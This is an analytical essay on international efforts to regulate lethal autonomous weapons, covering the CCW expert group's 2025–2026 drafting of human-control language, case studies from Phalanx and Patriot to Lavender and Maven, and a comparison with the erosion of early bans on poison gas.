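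Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The word "entirely" narrows this description much as "sole" narrowed the 1899 gas declaration. A system whose operator approves each strike in ten seconds still has a human in the loop, so it falls outside the description. Anthropic's concern about reliability applies just as strongly to a system whose operator cannot check its output, so the description covers fewer systems than the concern does.

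OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the department the next day and published part of it. Under the agreement, OpenAI's models "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule requires human control. The department's own policy on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, and no treaty mentions human control of autonomous weapons, so a lawyer for the department could argue that the ban never applies.

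As a technical safeguard, OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, so the department could not install them in a drone. That would prevent some uses, particularly where the enemy jams radio links, but a remote server could still choose targets for weapons that remain connected. A company can cut off a customer that breaks its terms, which no CCW party can do to another. But the customer can also go to a competitor with looser terms, as the department did here.

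### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The GGE's phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", began as a compromise between supporters of "meaningful human control" and the United States. Digital Watch noted that the November 2024 draft banned employing LAWS that operate without such control and judgement. By December 2025 the ban had become a statement that they are "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, followed by measures through which states "should ensure" it. Using a weapon without human control would itself have been a violation under the earlier wording, but under the later one an accuser would have to show that some other rule was broken.

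Several provisions in the December draft of the GGE on LAWS would nevertheless have affected the operator with ten seconds to decide. A human had to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. States were to limit the number of engagements a system could undertake autonomously. A separate section asked them to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, though only "as much as possible". An army that gave its operators ten seconds for each of 200 decisions would have struggled to show that it had tried to reduce this bias.

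Governments argued over these provisions in the Group's last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty, delivering Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked states to keep the measures in paragraph 36 and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair called his next version of the paragraph a compromise and sent it, with the surrounding paragraphs, to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September.

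The adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". In den Bosch told the committee preparing the review conference that the report requires both in order to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and that it specifies how people exercise them. Neither his account nor Türkiye's includes the term "context-appropriate", which was probably dropped from the report.

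*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the published report with the June draft. The table combines its findings with other accounts to show what happened to the measures in the December draft.

| Measure in December 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Probably kept, without the reference to ethics |
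| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Probably kept |
| A limit on the number of engagements | Deleted |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21, or weakened |
| A way to deactivate the system in time, or to make it deactivate or destroy itself | Probably kept |
| Use only against military objects | Deleted by July |

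The accounts conflict on mission parameters, the conditions that people set for the weapon before it starts. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate was still reading subparagraph (d) as a clause on these parameters. Either the Group deleted the clause that evening or it survived in a form that Hankyoreh 21 did not recognise as the same safeguard. The December draft had barred only "significant" changes, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) warned that this qualifier, which also appeared elsewhere in the text, invited permissive readings. On 3 September the chair adopted "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were ambiguous, though "material" is hardly more precise.

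Losing the limit on engagements matters most for the operator with ten seconds to decide. It was the only measure in the paragraph that directly addressed the volume of engagements, and high volume makes decisions reflexive. The Group also deleted every reference to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia, India and Israel had said that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Italy argued that people need these qualities to detect bias and prevent unintended attacks, abilities the operator lacks.

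A smaller change also weakened the text. The December draft asked states to ensure that people in the chain of command understood the capabilities and limits of their weapons. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text would require states to ensure only that these "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. A state whose operators had never learned how often the software errs would break the December rule, but it might meet the new one if a manual exists.

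### Whose control?

The new word order created an ambiguity. Most readers would take "human" to describe both nouns in "human judgement and control", but in "control and human judgment" it describes only the second. Machines can also exercise control, and engineers have spoken for decades of fire-control computers and flight-control software. Hankyoreh 21 attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and others, and reports that Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the original phrase because the new one could allow a machine to exercise the control.

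Greece also preferred the original, but its delegate accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. If the final version kept that clarification, as the chair's account suggests, it rules out the worst reading, that machines must control themselves. A good-faith reader would reject that reading anyway, since such a rule would be pointless. But the Group could have avoided the question by writing "human" twice.

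A government that divides control and judgement between different people is harder to answer. Pakistan drew a useful distinction between the two in September 2025. Human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Human control means having the power to carry out those judgements by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The operator with ten seconds has control, because pressing "reject" stops the strike. A legal adviser who approved rocket launchers as targets last week has exercised some judgement. Together they satisfy "control and human judgment", although the operator does not know enough to use the power to stop the attack and the adviser never sees the truck. The older phrase had the same weakness, since it did not require one person to have both.

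### The Turkish and Russian readings

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised earlier.

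The point about constant control is reasonable, and few supporters of meaningful human control would dispute it. Roff and Moyes, for example, did not ask for a person to steer the weapon throughout its flight. The claim about existing IHL has larger consequences. If the words add nothing to the law, an army that gives its operators ten seconds violates paragraph 36 only when it has already violated some other rule, and deleting the paragraph would not change what the law requires.

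The drafting history is an argument against this reading. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, explained in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the December draft moved the phrase on human judgement and control from the section on existing IHL to the section on obligations specific to LAWS. Delegates would have had no reason to move it if they all thought it merely restated IHL. But this was only a draft, and no delegation answered Türkiye when it spoke in September. The report isn't a treaty, so Türkiye's statement has no formal effect as a reservation. If a future protocol used the same words, however, Türkiye's lawyers would cite the statement as evidence that the parties never agreed on a new standard.

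Russia accepts human control as an important means of complying with IHL, but its delegate told the preparatory committee that the "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states", according to the United Nations transcript. Leaving some of these choices to states is reasonable, since armies organise their commands differently and no treaty could prescribe every drill. But a rule can leave the method to each state and still fix the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets each party choose how to destroy its stocks but requires it to destroy them all. Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions, so on its view each government would choose the method and judge whether it was adequate. The ten-second approval would then count as human control in any country whose government said so. Austria's delegate warned the same committee against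 "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

### Is loose wording defensible?

The best argument against a fixed minimum of human control is that contexts differ. A ship's crew may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a deliberate human decision about each one would get sailors killed without protecting any civilian. A weapon that finds and attacks trucks near a town needs far more supervision. A minimum of, say, sixty seconds per target would be unworkable for the ship and possibly too lax near the town. More human involvement is not always safer either, because tired and frightened soldiers also hit the wrong targets.

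This is a good argument against a single number, but it doesn't justify leaving the standard undefined. A rule can name the circumstances that matter, such as the presence of civilians, the type of target and the time available, and require more control as the risk increases. The measures in the December draft partly did this, but governments that praised flexibility helped to remove several of them.

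Defenders of loose wording also say it does no harm because IHL already binds every state. Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among those who thought existing law sufficient. IHL itself relies on vague terms. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and no treaty gives a ratio. Armies still train lawyers to apply the rule, and it affects what they bomb. But those lawyers know to compare civilian harm with military advantage, while the word "appropriate" gives them nothing to compare.

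The states that say IHL settles the question of human control do not agree on what IHL requires, as became clear in the last week of the talks. The June draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Austria said that this fully reflected existing obligations and that no delegation had ever objected to it. Israel replied that IHL requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, and does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States called the clause redundant, and the Group deleted it. If Austria was right, the Group removed a clear statement of a rule that still binds states, but if Israel was right, existing law permits more than many delegations had assumed.

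The adopted words do set some limits. No government could plausibly claim "control and human judgment" over a machine that it left running for a month in a populated area with nobody able to stop it. The words also support an expectation that people should remain responsible for killing, which *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) treats as an emerging norm. The ICRC's statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), still called for "meaningful human control", the phrase that the Group had avoided.

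The requirement of human control is least clear in the range between full manual control and full autonomy, where armies are most likely to operate. A government that wants to speed up its attacks can keep the operator but shorten the time for each decision from a minute to thirty seconds and then to ten, and the requirement does not clearly forbid any of these steps.

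## Weapons already in use, tested against the definitions

Armed forces already have weapons that fall between full manual control and full autonomy, and some navies have had them for more than forty years. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) divides them into air defences, systems that protect vehicles, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons. Six cases, including software that proposes targets but fires nothing, show how the definitions apply. Official inquiries document some of the details. Others are alleged by a party to the war or by anonymous witnesses, and a few are claimed only by companies that sell the weapons.

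### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx is the ship's gun that Britain discussed at the GGE in 2018. The US Navy put it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can make it hold fire. They can do little more, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres to the gun in five seconds.

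The navies that use Phalanx have documented accidents with it. In 1991 the gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy radar, and some of the rounds hit the battleship. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer who had given the order to fire too early, so having a person decide when to fire didn't prevent that accident.

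Patriot is an American missile battery that defends an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and, in automatic mode, launches interceptors unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a battery's computer in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the battery's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April another battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer then ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready.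 This was not an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched at once and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

Although a person made the decision to fire at the Tornado and a machine made it for the F/A-18, the cause was much the same. People trusted a wrong classification that they had no time to check. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

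### A missile that finds its own way

The pilot firing a fire-and-forget missile finds a ship or radar station, decides to attack it and launches. The missile then flies towards the target, switches on its own seeker and steers itself in without further help. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists some such weapons as semi-autonomous under American policy, because they attack targets that people have identified.

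Some guided weapons, such as a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates, do not choose a target. A missile that locks on after launch is a harder case, because at launch nobody has yet designated the exact object it should hit. In a 2025 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that an operator generally fires such a missile when the operator "anticipates" that it will find the intended target. That description is usually fair, but the operator can be wrong. In May 1982 Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at what they took to be a British aircraft carrier. A warship's decoys drew the missiles away, and their seekers locked onto the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* instead. The missiles hit the ship and killed twelve people.

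Users can set Britain's Brimstone missile to search a stretch of battlefield with its radar for objects that resemble armoured vehicles. Sari notes that a missile begins to function as an autonomous weapon once its release settings let the seeker accept any object of a given class within an area.

### Harpy

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It detects radar signals, compares them with a library of known hostile ones, and dives at a match without human approval. If the radar switches off in time, Harpy can abort the dive and resume searching. People write the library, pick the area and decide to launch, but they don't know which radar it will strike, or whether it will strike one.

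The company advertises Harpy's ability to select a target as an advantage, and independent specialists describe the weapon in the same way, so that ability is well established. The ability is less worrying than it sounds because civilians rarely have air-defence radars. But Harpy has no information about a radar's surroundings, so it would attack a launcher's radar parked beside a clinic just as it would attack one in an empty field.

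### Kargu-2 in Libya

Kargu-2 is a small armed quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. A March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on that country, made it famous as the first robot to hunt people. The Panel wrote that in 2020 drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down General Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

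The Panel documented that Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of the embargo. It did not identify any attack in which the drone chose its own target, or anyone killed that way. The Panel's use of "or" leaves open which machines did the hunting. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do, and even that is uncertain, because a drone that needs no data link may be searching for victims or homing on something an operator picked before the link broke. Sari adds that the account, even taken at face value, doesn't show that the drone carried out earlier targeting steps such as developing and validating a target.

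STM advertised autonomous and manual modes for the drone and praised its machine-learning software. After the Panel's report became news, the company's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. A company has reasons to exaggerate autonomy in a brochure and to play it down in a scandal, so neither statement is strong evidence of how autonomous the drone is.

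### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine rely on small drones that a pilot flies by watching live video. Jamming often cuts the video in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is software that takes over at that point. The pilot chooses the target by marking it on the screen. The software stores how that patch of the picture looks, finds it in each new frame, and steers the drone towards it for the last few seconds of flight. If smoke hides a truck the pilot has marked, the software may steer towards something nearby that looks similar.

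The use of drones that finish an attack on their own after a pilot marks the target is well documented. On the last day of 2025, *The New York Times* described Ukrainian pilots using them to strike through jamming. How much this terminal guidance helps is less certain. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that it raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and manufacturers advertise similar gains. These figures come largely from people who build or fly the drones, and nobody has published a controlled trial.

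Claims that drones in the war in Ukraine pick their own targets are allegations. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using a drone called the V2U that searches for and selects targets by itself, and published details of the commercial computer inside it. A drone with a powerful computer could run such software, but the hardware isn't evidence of what the drone did on a given flight. The allegation also comes from one side in the war.

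Press accounts from 2026 differ on whether the weapons already in use are autonomous. In March, reporters called the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and the Gulf semi-autonomous. In September, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already using weapons that can select targets and apply force to them on their own. That is true of Phalanx and Harpy, whatever is happening in Ukraine. The public evidence supports only that pilots choose the targets of most guided drones and that some drones may be choosing their own.

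### Lavender, and the war with Iran

Sari separates decision-support systems from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision comes between their proposals and any use of force. The American Project Maven, for example, marks objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora cross-references intelligence to suggest targets and may check whether a suspicious telephone is at a particular address.

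The best-known allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

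At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army and the insiders agree that a database existed and that people approved the strikes, but disagree about how much those people checked. Six insiders who describe the same routine deserve more weight than a general assurance, but outsiders can't test the figures without the army's records.

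The reports from Iran resemble those from Gaza but are much less detailed. In March 2026 *The Washington Post*, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Maven, by then a Palantir product that incorporated Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The American military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

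On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. According to *The New York Times*, preliminary findings by American investigators pointed to outdated data that still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Nobody has shown that AI caused the error, and an old database entry would mislead a person as easily as a machine. But the case shows that leaving the final decision to a person protects nobody if that person doesn't check the information behind it.

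### How the definitions classify the six cases

The table applies four definitions from the earlier discussion of autonomy. Each "yes" means that the weapon counts as autonomous.

| Case | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 | United States, 2023 | GGE report, September 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode | No | No | Yes, but generally exempt from senior review | Yes | Documented |
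| Homing missile fired at one ship or radar | No | No | No (semi-autonomous) | No | Documented |
| Harpy searching an area | No | No | Yes | Yes, with a possible way out | Advertised, and confirmed by specialists |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Presence documented; attacks without an operator alleged |
| Ukrainian drone whose pilot marks the target | No | No | No (semi-autonomous) | Probably no | Use documented; some hit rates only advertised |
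| Russian V2U, if it selects targets | No | No | Yes | Yes | Alleged |
| Lavender and Maven | No | No | No | Probably no | Maven's use documented; Lavender's use alleged and partly denied |

Every entry in the British and Chinese columns is "no". None of these machines understands a commander's intent, which the British definition required. Harpy can kill a radar crew, and nobody steers it during its search. If its operators also can't recall it, it has three of the five characteristics on China's list. It still falls outside the Chinese definition because it does not learn and does not attack indiscriminately. China bought Harpys in the 1990s, so its 2018 definition exempted a weapon it had owned for two decades.

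**Phalanx and Patriot.** The September 2026 report's test is what a system can do, and Patriot killed three airmen in 2003, so the "yes" stands even though a government could object that these weapons exist to stop missiles and that destroying a missile kills nobody. The same entry covers both Patriot accidents, although a person ordered one launch and a computer started the other. The classification therefore doesn't show how much control people had in either accident, which depends on the separate rules for human control.

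**Homing missiles.** A missile fired at one ship falls under the exception for a "specific target or specific group of targets". Several governments were uneasy about how broad this exception would be. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Germany preferred a characterization too broad to one too narrow, and thought a Brazilian proposal might keep the exclusion of fire-and-forget systems from going too far. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly, and did not want it to imply that excluded systems were exempt from other safeguards.

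The exception also fits poorly with the main sentence of paragraph 25, because the main sentence depends on what a system can do, while the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack. A Brimstone missile is therefore outside the characterization when a pilot fires it at one tank, but may be inside it an hour later when another pilot sends it to search a valley for tanks. A lawyer who reviews the missile before any army buys it can't know how pilots will use it. The safest course is to review it as an autonomous weapon, since it can be used as one, but a ministry that wants to avoid this could say that it plans only the first kind of use.

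**Harpy.** A Harpy that looks for any hostile radar in an area clearly counts as an autonomous weapon under both the American definition and the September 2026 report, because it finds individual targets within a class. A commander might avoid this by naming the radars of one air-defence battalion as the target and claiming to have chosen a "specific group", though Harpy would still select which radar to hit. The claim is weak if the radars have moved since the commander last saw them, or if its library of radar signals would also match a radar from another unit.

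**Kargu-2.** The American entry depends on disputed facts. The drone could select and engage targets by itself if the Panel was right about "fire, forget and find", but not if STM's chief executive was right. The events in Libya matter less under the September 2026 report, because a drone with a mode that could find and attack people is a LAWS even if every operator in Libya flew it by hand. An inspector could in principle check for such a mode by examining the drone's software, but Türkiye has said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

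**Ukrainian drones.** A drone that only follows an object its pilot has marked falls under the exception for specific targets. Even without the exception, it might not count as a LAWS, because it doesn't select the target. The table includes the word "probably" because the same camera and computer could also be used with software that recognises tanks. If the manufacturer ships the drone with that software switched off, the drone may still be "capable of" selecting a target. If an update would have to add the software later, the drone probably isn't capable yet, so two drones that look and fly the same could belong in different rows.

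**Lavender and Maven.** The software fires nothing, and people decide on each strike, so neither system is a weapon on its own. The phrase "operating together" makes this less certain. If an army connected targeting software to armed drones so that each proposal became an attack unless an officer pressed "reject", the combination could attack without intervention and would count as an autonomous weapon. The published accounts of Lavender and Maven don't describe such a setup. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened, however little thought went into it, so the report's rules on autonomous weapons would not cover the practice that has caused the most alarm.

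### Does practice lower the standard?

Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and her colleague Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that norms can emerge without a treaty, from the way engineers design weapons and armies train for and use them. Once enough people treat a small human role as normal, they judge the next weapon by that lower standard, which nobody has had to propose or defend in Geneva.

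Bode and Thomas Watts applied this idea to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which examined existing systems and several disasters, including the Patriot accidents. They found that crews had become supervisors of machines they did not fully understand, with too little information and only seconds to object. Governments seldom discussed this in the talks on autonomous weapons because they regarded such systems as old and acceptable. Bode and Watts argue that this silence helped to make minimal control look sufficient.

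The history of the GGE's text supports a good part of this argument. Britain's 2018 reading kept Phalanx outside the definition, and the chair's 2026 exception for specific targets did the same for homing missiles. The American directive exempts human-supervised defensive weapons from its senior review. In each case governments fitted the wording to weapons they already owned. One would expect practice to shape a rule this way, and governments did it openly.

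The human role is also shrinking in places where it matters more. Sari observes that automatic guns and missiles have mostly fired at objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is extending automatic targeting to more kinds of target and more crowded places. A supervisor with five seconds to stop a gun firing at a missile over open sea risks little by letting it fire, but an officer who spends 20 seconds checking a person's name risks killing someone who has nothing to do with the war. If officers came to see these as the same kind of decision, practice would have lowered the standard in the way Bode, Huelss and Watts describe.

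The argument is weakest at its starting point, because a standard can fall only if it was once higher, and air defence has long relied on machines. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the automation back to SAGE, a network that directed US air defence from the late 1950s. SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft. The operators gave the orders, though SAGE could later send updates directly to the shooters. The US Navy began developing a smaller version for its fleets in 1956. Weapons that automated the whole engagement followed, well before anyone proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. Since 1943, torpedoes that homed on the sound of a ship's propellers had been seeking targets out of sight of the crews that fired them.

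It is hard to say that Phalanx lowered a norm of human control, because it's doubtful that states ever had one for defending ships against missiles. The claim is stronger for attacks on people on land, where a soldier or pilot has usually picked the victim, so a shift away from that would be a real change. Landmines are the large exception, and many states have banned them.

The disasters are also ambiguous evidence. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending as if to attack. More trust in the machine might have saved the passengers. Bode and Watts could fairly answer that the crew's confusion is part of what goes wrong when people supervise complex systems at speed, but the case would then be evidence of bad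 decisions in general, not of a declining standard of control.

The argument can also become circular if it treats armies' use of weapons with little human control as evidence of the new norm, and their insistence that humans remain in control as evidence that the phrase has lost its meaning. Evidence for a norm therefore has to include something other than the practice the norm is supposed to explain, and the excuses are the most useful evidence. STM said that an operator has to push the button, the Israeli army said that analysts examine each target, and Admiral Cooper said that humans make the final decisions. None of them said that it no longer matters whether a person decides, so by the test that applied to tear gas, all three accept the rule.

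An army that counts 20 seconds of review as human control may be narrowing the definition of an autonomous weapon. Germany's defenders made the same kind of argument when they said that gas cylinders were not projectiles, without claiming that gas was acceptable in general. Much depends on whether other governments accept the army's interpretation. They have not protested much about Lavender on these grounds, though many have condemned the bombing of Gaza for other reasons.

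Several facts suggest that minimal human control is not generally accepted. Israel Aerospace Industries followed Harpy with Harop, a loitering munition that gives people more control because an operator watches through its camera and can call off the attack. Ukrainian pilots still choose their targets, although jamming gives them a strong reason to leave that to the drone. This may only be because the software isn't good enough yet. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister then in charge of Ukraine's drone programme, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. But the United States and Russia, which use some of the most advanced of these weapons, oppose new binding rules.

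Evidence that armies or governments upheld the standard when doing so put them at a disadvantage would count clearly against Bode, Huelss and Watts. Armies might keep drone pilots even after getting a reliable way to let drones choose human targets, or respond to an error by giving operators more time, even if that meant fewer strikes. Governments might criticise an ally for approving targets too quickly. After the 2003 accidents, the American army revised Patriot's procedures and kept the automatic mode. This is weak evidence either way, since the army wanted to stop shooting down its own side.

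Better counts would also help, because a change in wording can look like a change in the weapons themselves. In February 2024 the Congressional Research Service wrote that LAWS were not yet in widespread development, and by September 2026 The Express Tribune was describing weapons that select targets as already in use. Part of that difference is real, and part comes from which weapons each writer had in mind. Armies could publish how long operators spend on each target and how often they reject one. If operators rejected almost none of thousands of proposals with a known error rate of 10 per cent, that would show their approval had become a formality.

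No government in these six cases has both admitted that its weapon selected a human target by itself and defended the strike as lawful without claiming that anyone approved it. That would be the strongest evidence for the argument.

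## Does the comparison between gas and autonomous weapons hold?

The first ban on gas failed within sixteen years, and the GGE's text has gaps that resemble the ones in that ban. Someone who expects the same failure again is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The 1899 gas declaration left usable versions of the banned weapon outside its wording.
2. States used those versions because the wording allowed it.
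3. Each use made the next one easier.
4. "Autonomy" and "human control" leave similar versions outside the wording.
5. States have similar motives to use them.

From these premises it is supposed to follow that rules on autonomous weapons will erode too.

The first premise is true, since gas cylinders were not "projectiles" and a shell with enough explosive had more than one "object". But the conclusion leaves out what happened after the gas rules collapsed between 1915 and 1918. The rules recovered, and by 1993 states were ready to ban even the possession of chemical weapons. A forecast based on gas should include this recovery or explain why rules on autonomous weapons would not recover too.

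### Did the wording cause the gas attacks?

The claim that states used gas because the wording allowed it implies that they would have held back if the wording had been stricter. The German evidence from 1915 is mixed. By Haber's account, Falkenhayn wanted to stay within the law, but he chose cylinders largely because shells were scarce. A year later, France and Germany both fired phosgene shells, which the declaration plainly covered.

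Italy and Japan are clearer cases. In 1930 both told Britain that the Geneva Protocol prohibited even tear gas. Italy, a party to the Protocol, sprayed mustard gas from aircraft on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither government needed a loophole to use gas, and both had already rejected the most obvious one, an exemption for tear gas.

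In the Second World War, by contrast, the law on gas had gaps that armies mostly did not exploit. A lawyer could still read the Protocol's French text as leaving out tear gas, many parties had reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and the United States had not ratified. The armies also had plenty of gas. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, the first nerve agent, which the Allies discovered only in 1945. Yet none of the armies fighting in Europe made gas a regular weapon, not even tear gas, which would have been the easiest to defend legally.

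Historians largely agree on three reasons for this restraint, according to the political scientists Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996). Each side warned the other that it would retaliate in kind. Governments felt a general abhorrence of gas, which public opinion and the Protocol reinforced. The armed forces were also not ready to use it.

There is strong evidence for deterrence. Churchill and Roosevelt both publicly threatened to answer gas with gas. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but his answer was as much of a deterrent as if it had been true. In July 1944 Churchill asked his planners to consider using gas "in cold blood", and they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

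Fear of retaliation explains less in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald note that the United States did not use gas on Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, even though it would have worked very well there and Japan could not have retaliated effectively. They probably overstate how firm that restraint was, because General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested in May 1945 trying gas on isolated pockets of defenders. They also list later wars in which armies refrained without facing a threat in kind, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Counting Vietnam assumes that tear gas is not poison gas, which is disputed, because American forces used thousands of tonnes of the tear gas CS there.

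Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which killed far more people. They answer that politicians had spent twenty years treating gas as a special horror. By the same reasoning, the norm against gas partly caused armies' unreadiness to use it, because officers put little effort into a weapon that their governments might never let them use. This seems right as a long-run explanation, but when governments were deciding whether to use gas, their advisers mostly talked about retaliation and about how gas would slow their own troops.

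The use of gas against Ethiopia and China fits two explanations equally well. Neither country could retaliate in kind, so there was no deterrent. European governments also did not treat either country as a full equal, and Italy's defence was that Ethiopia was not worthy "of the rank of a civilized nation". Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo developed as a rule among "civilised" states and was weaker elsewhere. The 1899 declaration had a similar limit in its text, since it protected only the states that were party to it.

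### Three rules in the same war

If gaps in the wording caused violations, states should have violated the most precise rule least. The American political scientist Jeffrey Legro tested something close to this in 1997 by comparing three Second World War norms, which restricted submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. He judged each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it.

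The submarine rule was by far the most specific. The 1936 London protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany accepted the rule that year. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Germany abandoned the rule in the waters around Britain within a year. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

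Experts drafted rules on bombing in 1923, but no government adopted them. Early wartime restraint broke down in 1940, and by 1942 British bombers were attacking whole cities. The gas rule held better than either, despite its disputed adjective and its reservations.

Legro attributed the outcomes to the habits and beliefs of the armed services. The German navy had planned to use submarines against trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing. No major army had made gas central to its plans. An organisation that has trained for years to fight in one way will press for permission to do so, regardless of the treaty.

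Legro's comparison covers only three rules in one war, and the submarine rule had a defect unrelated to clarity. A submarine had no room for a liner's passengers, and one that surfaced to stop a ship risked a radio call for help or a shell from a hidden gun. Obeying the rule meant giving up most of the weapon's value. The comparison therefore shows that precision cannot save a rule that requires more than a navy at war is willing to give up, and that a looser rule may survive if armies have little use for the weapon, but it does not show that precision is useless.

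Precision may even make a rule more likely to collapse. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn studied six cases in which states successfully challenged an established norm. When the challengers were stronger than the defenders, a precise norm in a changing setting disappeared because nobody could reinterpret it to fit the new conditions, while a vague norm in a stable setting survived with a narrower scope.

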